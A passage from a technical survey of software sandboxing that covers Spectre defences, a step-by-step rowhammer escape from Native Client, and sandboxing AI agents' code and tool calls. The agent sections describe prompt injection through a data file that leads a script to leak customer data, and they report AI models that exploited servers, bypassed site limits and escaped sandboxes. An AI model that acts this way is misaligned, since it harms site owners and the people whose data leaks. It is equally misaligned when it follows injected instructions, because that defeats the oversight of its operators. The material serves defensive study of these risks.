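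One remedy is a fence, an instruction that makes the processor wait until earlier instructions have finished. Disselkoen and colleagues tried three ways of placing fences in SPEC 2006 programs, with average slowdowns ranging from 2.8 to 12.5 times.

### Swivel's two designs

Swivel changes Lucet's compiler so that the compiled code needs very few fences. It divides the guest's code into linear blocks, which can contain a jump, call or return only at the end. Each block masks its own addresses and uses a reserved register for the base of linear memory, so the block is safe even if the processor enters it by mistake. The remaining danger is a jump into the middle of a block.

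Swivel-SFI works on existing processors. It keeps return addresses on a separate stack and replaces return instructions with computed jumps, which avoids the return predictor. It also clears the branch target buffer whenever control enters or leaves a guest. Only the kernel may clear this buffer, so Swivel-SFI uses a custom Linux kernel module.

Swivel-CET uses newer Intel processors, which keep a protected copy of return addresses and stop speculating if a computed jump lands anywhere except on a marked instruction. Their memory protection keys stop the host from reading guests' memory, even speculatively, except while it copies data across the boundary.

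Both designs come in two versions, which differ in how they handle poisoning through conditional branches. The faster version places each guest's code at random addresses, which makes attacks harder but not impossible, because an attacker has trouble finding jumps that share a predictor entry. The stricter version of Swivel-SFI turns every conditional branch into a computed jump with two possible targets, so the branch depends only on the predictor that the kernel can clear.

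The stricter version of Swivel-CET gives each block a label. Before a jump, the code calculates the label of the block that should come next, and the block that actually runs compares it with its own. If they differ, conditional moves set the base registers to zero. Later memory accesses go to unmapped addresses and leave no trace in the data cache.

The table shows slowdowns on SPEC 2006 compared with unmodified Lucet, which is itself slower than native code.

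| Version | Average | Worst program |
|---|---|---|
| Swivel-SFI, random placement | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| Swivel-CET, random placement | 2.6% | 6.1% |
| Swivel-SFI, strict | 47.3% | 86.1% |
| Swivel-CET, strict | 96.3% | 240.2% |

The faster version was not always faster on a web server that started a new guest for each request. Random placement requires copying the guest's code every time, which takes longer than some requests do. These are the requests per second for Swivel-SFI:

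| Task | Lucet | Random placement | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in an HTML template | 4,810 | 803 | 2,900 |
| Convert XML to JSON | 531 | 459 | 350 |
| Re-encode a JPEG image | 38.2 | 36.9 | 26.4 |
| Classify an image | 2.05 | 2.03 | 1.11 |

Clearing the predictor also slows calls between the guest and the host. A call from the guest to the host took 0.07 microseconds in Lucet and 1.26 in Swivel-SFI. It took 0.08 in the strict version of Swivel-CET, which does not clear the predictor.

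All three attacks worked against Lucet on an Intel Skylake processor, and Swivel-SFI stopped them. The evidence for Swivel-CET is weaker because only the attack on returns worked against Lucet on the newer processor that Swivel-CET requires. The researchers thought the other two attacks might need more knowledge of that processor's predictors. The Swivel-CET prototype also reused labels, although its security depends on each block having a unique one.

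Cauligi and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Swivel, later analysed its claims mathematically. They showed that Swivel-SFI prevents breakouts if the processor predicts only targets that the jump could properly reach. They could not prove that it prevents poisoning, because a processor can still mispredict after the kernel has cleared the predictor. Swivel's developers had argued that an attacker could no longer cause such a misprediction deliberately, but the analysis did not cover that argument.

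Cauligi and colleagues could rule out poisoning attacks on Swivel-CET only when the leak is through the data cache. If a secret is already in a register, mispredicted code can branch on it and reveal it in other ways, such as timing. Swivel also assumes that the host holds no secrets of its own, which is reasonable for a small program that only starts guests, but not for a browser.

### Defences in Wasmtime and LFI

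According to the security documentation for Wasmtime, a WebAssembly engine, its defences cover function-table lookups, the `br_table` instruction and explicit bounds checks on memory. The Bytecode Alliance (2020) told users that these defences would soon be on by default and would make explicit bounds checks slightly slower. The defences also blocked the critical Cranelift flaw of April 2026 on hosts with default settings.

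The defences have also had bugs. In April 2026, *winch* (alexcrichton, 2026) fixed one in the Winch compiler, where a comparison always used 32 bits even when the numbers were longer.

The main gap in Wasmtime's Spectre defences is protection against attacks that exploit the prediction of computed jumps. In the discussion *Mitigating Spectre attacks* (cfallin, 2022), a developer acknowledged that Wasmtime had no specific defence against these attacks and hoped that hardware checks on jump targets would help. An Arm engineer replied that Arm's version of those checks would not help, because it relies on exceptions that most processors do not raise during speculative execution. The developers closed the discussion in September 2025, saying that Wasmtime had a "basic set" of defences and that they were tracking further ones separately.

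cfallin proposed counting each guest's mispredictions. If a guest exceeded its quota, the engine would replace the guest's code with a copy that has a fence before every computed jump. Other guests would keep running at full speed. Another developer objected that a guest could still leak data slowly while staying under the quota. The reply was that the host could set the quota according to how much leakage was acceptable.

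Yedidia argues that LFI's design prevents breakouts by construction, because a guest may safely jump anywhere in its own region. This is convincing for mispredicted branches within the guest, since each load uses a guarded address, but less so for computed jumps, whose predicted targets may lie outside the region. Swivel clears the branch target buffer to prevent such predictions.

Yedidia proposes preventing poisoning with a feature of newer Arm processors called software context numbers. The runtime would give itself and each guest a different number, and the processor would keep predictions made under one number from influencing code that runs under another. This needs no change to the guest's code, but the runtime has to change the number on every crossing. Yedidia could not easily measure the overhead because Linux did not yet enable the feature. LLVM's current documentation for LFI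 does not describe any defence against Spectre.

In LFI's faster modes, which leave reads unconfined, a guest does not need speculation to read the host's data.

### Separate processes

Chrome and Firefox put different websites in different processes, so a malicious page that uses Spectre to read all the memory its process can access should not find another site's passwords there. This protects against breakouts without changing the compiler and also covers trusted code such as V8's C++ functions.

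Edge computing companies, which run customers' code close to users, have more difficulty with this approach. Disselkoen and colleagues reported in 2021 that Fastly and Cloudflare ran many customers' guests in one process to avoid the overhead of starting and switching processes. As a compromise, Cloudflare stops the clock a guest can read whenever that guest's code is running, and it can move a guest that behaves suspiciously into its own process.

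Separate processes do not prevent poisoning, because programs that take turns on a processor core can share its predictors. The operating system can clear the branch target buffer when it switches processes, but Disselkoen and colleagues report that this was uncommon because it slowed programs down. They also tried running the host and its guests on different cores, but found that moving between cores for every call was too slow.

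*Training Solo* (Wiebing and Giuffrida, 2025) showed that on Intel processors an attacker can sometimes get the victim's own jumps to train the predictor, in which case keeping different programs' predictions apart does not help. *FLOP* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) showed that some recent Apple processors also predict the values that loads will return, and used this to read secrets in Safari and Chrome. A guard still forces an address into range if the processor mispredicts the guest's pointer, but an engine that loads the base of linear memory before each access might use a mispredicted base. *Triosecuris* (2026) presents a formally verified protection against mispredicted jumps.

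### Rowhammer

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, in rows of cells. Reading a row drains its cells and recharges them, which slightly disturbs the rows beside it. The chip restores every row's charge about every 64 milliseconds. If a program reads a row often enough in that time, it can change a bit in a neighbouring row, even one it has no access to.

In 2015, Seaborn and Dullien used this effect to escape from Native Client on 64-bit x86. Native Client's verifier inspects the code once, before it runs, and the page table then keeps the guest from writing to it, but neither measure prevents a bit in the code from changing without a write.

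The attack targets the instructions that confine computed jumps. They force the address in `rax` into the sandbox and then jump to it. One changed bit in the last instruction selects a different register:

```
FF E0    jump to the address in rax
FF E1    jump to the address in rcx
```

No guard applies to `rcx`, so the guest can now jump to any address, including one in the middle of an instruction. Seaborn and Dullien hid a system call there, inside the constant of a harmless instruction.

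The full attack works like this:

1. Fill 250 MB of the sandbox with copies of the guarded jump. Native Client allows this because every copy passes the verifier.
2. Pick random pairs of addresses in that code and read them over and over. After each read, use the `clflush` instruction to remove the data from the cache, so that the next read goes to the memory chip.
3. Search the code for changed bits, which is possible because a guest may read its own code.
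4. If a change is useful, jump to the hidden system call. Otherwise, continue.

The two addresses in a pair have to be in different rows of the same bank, a group of rows that can have only one row active at a time. On a machine with 16 banks, a random pair has about a 1 in 16 chance of meeting this condition. The attack could use 13% of the possible bit changes, and Seaborn and Dullien thought more work would raise that share.

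Memory bits changed in 15 of the 29 laptops tested. The sample was small and not representative, and all the laptops had an older type of memory without error correction. Several desktop computers showed no changes, perhaps because their memory could correct errors.

ARM64 has the same weakness as x86. One changed bit would turn LFI's guarded jump `br x28` into `br x29`, which uses an unguarded register. Machine code from a WebAssembly compiler is also vulnerable.

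### Banning the cache-flush instruction

Native Client's developers changed the verifier to reject `clflush`. This was easy because guests had little use for the instruction and the verifier already inspected all their code. An operating system could not do the same for ordinary programs, since x86 processors gave it no way to disable `clflush`. Portable Native Client had some protection even before the change, because its translator chose the machine instructions and an attacker would first have needed a bug in the translator to produce `clflush`. WebAssembly guests do not choose their machine instructions either.

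Seaborn and Dullien warned that a program might also push the target out of the cache by reading enough other data, or bypass the cache with special x86 instructions. In *Rowhammer.js*, first published in 2015, Gruss, Maurice and Mangard used the first method to change bits from JavaScript with only ordinary memory accesses. In 2016, Qiao and Seaborn used the second, changing bits with non-temporal stores, which write to memory without keeping the data in the cache.

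A verifier can also ban non-temporal stores, which can slow programs that copy large amounts of data, but it cannot ban ordinary reads. Rejecting `clflush` therefore blocked the published attack on Native Client and made others harder, but it did not make the checked code reliable.

A lasting repair has to come from the memory system. Chips and memory controllers can count how often a program activates a row and refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits change. Refreshing all memory more often helps less. On one laptop, Seaborn and Dullien could change a bit in under five minutes before an update that probably raised the refresh rate, and in almost 40 minutes after it. Built-in protections have also failed. *Phoenix*, a 2025 paper from ETH Zurich and Google, reported bit changes in all 15 of the newer DDR5 memory modules tested.

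### What software can fix by itself

Software can stop a guest from bypassing a bounds check, and doing so adds little overhead. LFI's guards already force addresses into range, and Wasmtime needs only an extra conditional move for each explicit check.

Mispredicted jumps are harder to defend against. Even Swivel-SFI, the software-only design, needs the kernel to clear a branch predictor, and its strict version adds 47% to the running time of code that is already slower than native. A host that runs hostile guests and holds valuable secrets is often better off keeping the secrets in another process and using the sandbox for everything else. For rowhammer, a verifier can only remove the easiest methods of attack, so the host also needs memory that resists it.

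## Running AI-generated code and tool calls in software sandboxes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model outputs code or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments. The software runs the code or tool, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again to get the next action.

AI-generated code often runs without review, and it may contain mistakes. An attacker can also influence the code by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the model reads, which is called prompt injection. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) therefore treats the agent itself as the adversary and assumes that it has full control inside its sandbox, whatever made it hostile. Native Client's developers made much the same assumption about downloaded programs.

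### What agents run

Many requests are to run short scripts. For example, a model that has to total a column of sales figures may write ten lines of Python and read the printed result.

Coding agents also run shell commands to install packages, compile programs and run tests. Wang and Zheng (2026) note in *Sandlock* that one task can involve dozens of such commands a minute. The commands start other programs and rely on an ordinary file system, so they need a full operating system.

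Strangers may have written the plug-in tools that an agent uses to search the web, send email or read a calendar. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, can install "skills", which are written instructions that may include programs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that marketplaces offer over a million skills and that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026.

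| What the agent runs | Suitable sandbox | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Short Python or JavaScript calculation | interpreter compiled to WebAssembly | some libraries are missing |
| Tool with one narrow job | tool compiled to WebAssembly | a developer has to build it for WebAssembly |
| Shell commands on a developer's own machine | restricted process or container | the guest shares the host's kernel |
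| Shell commands from hostile or unknown customers | microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel | slower to start |

### Python in Pyodide

Pyodide is a WebAssembly build of CPython, the standard Python interpreter. The interpreter is the guest, and it reads the model's script as data. Pyodide runs in browsers and in Node.js and Deno, which run JavaScript outside browsers.

Pyodide includes a bridge that lets Python code use JavaScript objects. In a web page, this gives the Python code little extra power, because the browser already confines the page's JavaScript. In Node.js, JavaScript can normally open files and start other programs, so Python code can use the bridge to do the same.

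Several products relied on Pyodide as a sandbox anyway. Grist, a spreadsheet program that uses Python for formulas, offered it for opening untrusted documents. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24002* (2026) explains that Pyodide "does not have a useful sandbox barrier" on Node.js, so a malicious document could start any process on the server. Grist fixed this by running Pyodide under Deno, which blocks access to files, the network and other programs unless the host allows it.

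The tool mcp-run-python, which runs Python written by AI models, had the same weakness. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) attributes it to a lack of isolation between Pyodide and the surrounding JavaScript. The tool already used Deno, but GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Run-Python package* (2026) list a second flaw: Deno's settings let a script contact other services on the same machine. GCVE's *GHSA-pfv4-wmph-5gc6* (2026) recommends disabling the bridge or moving the code into a separate container to secure the tool.

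In both products, the boundary between the guest and its host's functions failed. Neither product's advisories describe an escape from WebAssembly's linear memory. Through Pyodide, the script could reach an environment with far more access than the script needed.

Underhill describes a related mistake. Blocking Python modules such as `os` and `subprocess`, which normally give access to files and other programs, does not close the bridge, even though the result looks like a sandbox.

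The workflow tool n8n replaced Pyodide. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68668* (December 2025) reported that anyone allowed to edit workflows could run commands on the host with n8n's privileges. Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node* says that n8n had introduced a runner for native Python and made it the default in version 2.0.0.

Users could escape from that runner too, but a separate container limited what an attacker gained. According to Corgea's *n8n has a Python sandbox escape*, if the host had put the runner in its own container, the script escaped only into that container. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) describes another escape, published in June, that also led to the runner's container.

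JavaScript sandboxes that share a process with their host have similar problems. One such sandbox, vm2, runs untrusted JavaScript inside Node.js. OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) reports that in vm2 version 3.10.4, guest code could obtain the host's `process` object and use it to run commands.

### WebAssembly tools in IronClaw

IronClaw is a Rust rewrite of OpenClaw with security as the main goal. It runs tools in a WebAssembly sandbox, where they can access only the agent's workspace directory and web addresses on an allowlist. Four permissions control what each tool may do, such as reading workspace files or calling other tools.

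IronClaw's sandbox covers only tools that IronClaw calls directly. Many agents also use tools from MCP servers, which are separate programs that offer tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. IronClaw does not run these tools in WebAssembly.

Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on IronClaw and three other agents. Some attacks used a malicious skill, and others came from a person who could send the agent messages. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

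| Agent | Isolation | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | none by default | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted container | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | WebAssembly for directly called tools | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Linux sandbox, which the researchers switched on | 7 | 8 | 1 |

IronClaw stopped attempts to steal stored credentials and overwrite the agent's code. But an attacker could still read another user's data, change the agent's settings and logs, and make it send messages to strangers. The attacker could also make IronClaw fetch any web page, despite the list of permitted addresses. Pirch and colleagues warn that restricting one channel does not help if the agent can reach the network another way.

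The agents mixed different users' data and gave the model more authority than it needed, so most of these attacks did not require breaking WebAssembly's memory protection. Nanobot, which does not use WebAssembly for isolation, blocked all five attacks on its host's files and secrets, while IronClaw blocked four. The totals are only a rough guide because some attacks are more serious than others, and four attacks did not apply to IronClaw, which has fewer features.

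### ToolPro's single host call

ToolPro, a research system that Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Endpoints*, describe, gives the guest just one way to affect anything outside. An agent usually calls a web service one request at a time and consults the model after each reply. With ToolPro, the model writes a program that makes all the requests. In simplified form, a program that hides draft notes might be:

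```
for id from 1 to 10:
    note = CALL("get_note", id, READ)
    if note is a draft:
        CALL("hide_note", id, WRITE)
```

The service then handles the program as follows:

1. Rewrite it into a restricted form of Rust that has no threads, unsafe memory operations, or direct access to files and the network.
2. Compile it to WebAssembly and run it in Wasmtime.
3. At each `CALL`, check that the program has correctly labelled the request as one that only reads data or one that changes it.
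4. Make the request and return the result to the program.

The labels help when a program fails partway through. If a program hides three notes and then crashes, ToolPro repairs it and runs it again, but returns the saved results for those three changes instead of repeating them. Avoiding repeats matters more for requests such as placing an order, where a second request would do harm. If the repaired program changes or reorders the earlier requests, ToolPro goes back to making calls one at a time.

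In tests of ToolPro with a client in Beijing and a server in Sydney, writing a program took seven to eight seconds, compiling it took a little over five, and the sandbox stage took about 2.5. Despite these steps, the programs saved time on long tasks over slow networks. For eight requests with a network delay of two seconds, they took 17.5 seconds, compared with 30.5 for ToolPro's step-by-step mode. With delays of 100 milliseconds or less, the step-by-step mode was slightly faster. An interpreter such as Pyodide avoids the compilation step because it runs the model's script directly.

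A single host call gives the service one place to log and refuse requests, but Liu and colleagues tested speed and accuracy rather than resistance to attack. The labels show only whether a request changes data, so a request to delete every note would pass if the program labelled it correctly. The service still needs rules about which requests each user may make.

### Confining a whole process or machine

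Sandlock runs an ordinary Linux command and uses the kernel to restrict it. Rules that the host knows in advance, such as which directories the command may read, go into the kernel before the command starts. A separate supervisor program handles decisions that depend on the request, such as whether a network address is on the permitted list. Sandlock can also hold back file changes until the host decides whether to keep them.

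SideKernel gives a coding agent its own Linux kernel in a microVM on a Mac. To take over the Mac, the agent would have to escape from the software that runs the virtual machine. The agent can still change any of the user's files that the microVM shares with it.

| | ToolPro | Sandlock | SideKernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it confines | one generated program | a command and the processes it starts | a coding agent and everything it runs |
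| Startup | over 5 seconds to compile | about 5 milliseconds | about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, another microVM |
| Compatibility | restricted Rust programs | ordinary Linux programs, on Linux 6.12 or later | ordinary Linux programs, on a Mac |
| Main code to trust | Wasmtime and the host call | the host's kernel and Sandlock's supervisor | virtual machine software and file sharing |

ToolPro's delay comes from compiling new code for each task. A WebAssembly guest that the host has already compiled starts much faster. In Swivel's tests, the unmodified Lucet server could start several thousand guests per second, one for each request.

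The startup times for Sandlock and Firecracker come from Wang and Zheng. In their test, Docker, the most widely used container system, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run a trivial command. Python, Node.js and common build tools worked in Sandlock without changes, although some needed access to temporary directories. Sandlock also passed all ten of its developers' access checks, but those checks did not include attacks on the kernel. Wang and Zheng recommend using a microVM instead when hostile customers share a machine.

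Compatibility affects security because people may turn off a sandbox that gets in their way. In Prasakis's survey of 68 people who used coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. Respondents had trouble with setup and file sharing, among other things. Prasakis recruited them mainly through personal contacts and Georgia Tech, so the percentage may not apply to users in general.

### One script and four events

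Suppose an agent has to summarize `sales.csv`, a file that contains customers' names and comments. One comment contains an attacker's hidden instructions. The model reads them and writes a Python script that follows them. The host runs the script in a Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, with these limits:

- The guest may read one directory, which contains only `sales.csv`, and may not write to it.
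- The guest has no network access.
- The guest must finish within ten seconds.
- The guest may call one host function, `send_report(address, text)`, which emails a report.

The script could then cause any of the following:

The script runs an endless loop, `while True: pass`. The compiled interpreter uses a Wasmtime feature to regularly compare a counter with its deadline. When the deadline passes after ten seconds, the interpreter traps and the host discards the guest.

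Python checks list indexes, so the script uses a bug in one of the interpreter's C libraries to attempt an out-of-range write. The guest has 64 MiB of linear memory, starting at machine address 0x500000000. The library tries to write at position 0x0F000000 (240 MiB), which is machine address 0x50F000000. The pages there are inaccessible, so the guest traps. A write below 64 MiB would succeed, but it could damage only the guest's own memory.

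The script tries to read AWS credentials by opening `/home/ana/.aws/credentials`. The guest has no handle for a directory that contains this file, so the runtime denies the request. The script gets an error and can continue.

A sandboxed script can leak data through a tool it is permitted to use. For example, a script might read `sales.csv` and call `send_report` with an attacker's address and the full contents of the file. The host would send the email because each memory access is in range, the script may read the file, and the host has allowed the function.

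The sandbox stops the loop, the write and the attempt to read credentials if the engine and runtime work correctly. It does not stop the leak, because the leak uses the same file and function as a legitimate report.

The host could prevent the script from emailing the data to an attacker by choosing the address itself and letting the script supply only the text. The script could then no longer send reports to new people.

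Removing `send_report` would not be enough if the agent has other tools. The script could print the customer data, which the agent's software would add to the text given to the model. The model might then fetch a web address containing that data, which would send it to whoever runs the website. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied put trusted and untrusted data into the same text.

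Sandlock lets developers divide a task into stages with different permissions. For example, one stage can read private files without network access, while another can use the network without access to those files. But the stages pass data to each other, and Sandlock does not check what that data contains, so a stage that an attacker controls could pass customer names to the stage with network access.

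A list of permitted network addresses has a similar gap. Wang and Zheng point out that an attacker's service may share an address with a legitimate one. Sandlock can check a web request's host, path and type, but it can check encrypted requests only if the guest accepts a special certificate that lets Sandlock read them.

### Harm through permitted network access

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported cases in which its models used network access in ways that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action:

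- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. In response, it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

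In a test with more serious results, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended task in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

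A memory sandbox would not have prevented these actions, because a confined guest can still submit a form or attack a server if the host sends its requests. Removing network access does prevent them, but many agents need that access for their work. Another option is to check each action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a weaker guarantee than removing network access, because the classifier can miss things.

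Anthropic also searched records of its recent internal evaluations for sandbox escapes. It found none in evaluations that used its own sandbox software, but models had taken advantage of several configuration mistakes. Prasakis, however, cites an OpenAI agent system that exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to escape its sandbox and reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

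### Is WebAssembly "mathematically secure"?

Some papers on agents claim much more for WebAssembly than the evidence supports. In *Type-Checked Compliance*, Rashie (2026) calls it a "mathematically secure sandbox" and says that its protected call stack makes control-flow hijacking "mathematically impossible". The source Rashie cites for the first claim is a blog post comparing ways to run untrusted code, not a proof.

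The idea has some basis, because WebAssembly's type system has a soundness proof. But no proof covers an entire widely used engine, as Wasmtime's critical compiler flaws of 2026 showed, and the existing proofs don't cover leaks through speculative execution.

An attacker can redirect a WebAssembly program's control flow even if the engine has no bugs. WebAssembly protects return addresses, but Lehmann and colleagues' attack on a Node.js server redirected a function call and still passed the engine's type check.

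Rashie prefers WebAssembly to containers because containers share the host's kernel, and a kernel bug could let a guest escape. But a WebAssembly engine also runs on the host's kernel, often in the same process as the host program. A guest that escapes through a compiler bug gets whatever access that process has. Hosts can limit the damage by running the engine in a restricted process or a microVM, much as Native Client put an outer sandbox around its inner one.

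Rashie's main proposal controls more directly which actions an agent may take. An AI system translates a company's rules into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Before a financial agent makes a trade, software must prove that the trade follows those rules, for example that it does not exceed 10% of the available capital. This could stop a harmful action that a memory sandbox would allow. However, the proof covers only the translated rules, which may not match the company's own, and Rashie identifies the translation as the system's main weakness. An attacker who can influence it might get a forbidden trade approved with a valid proof.
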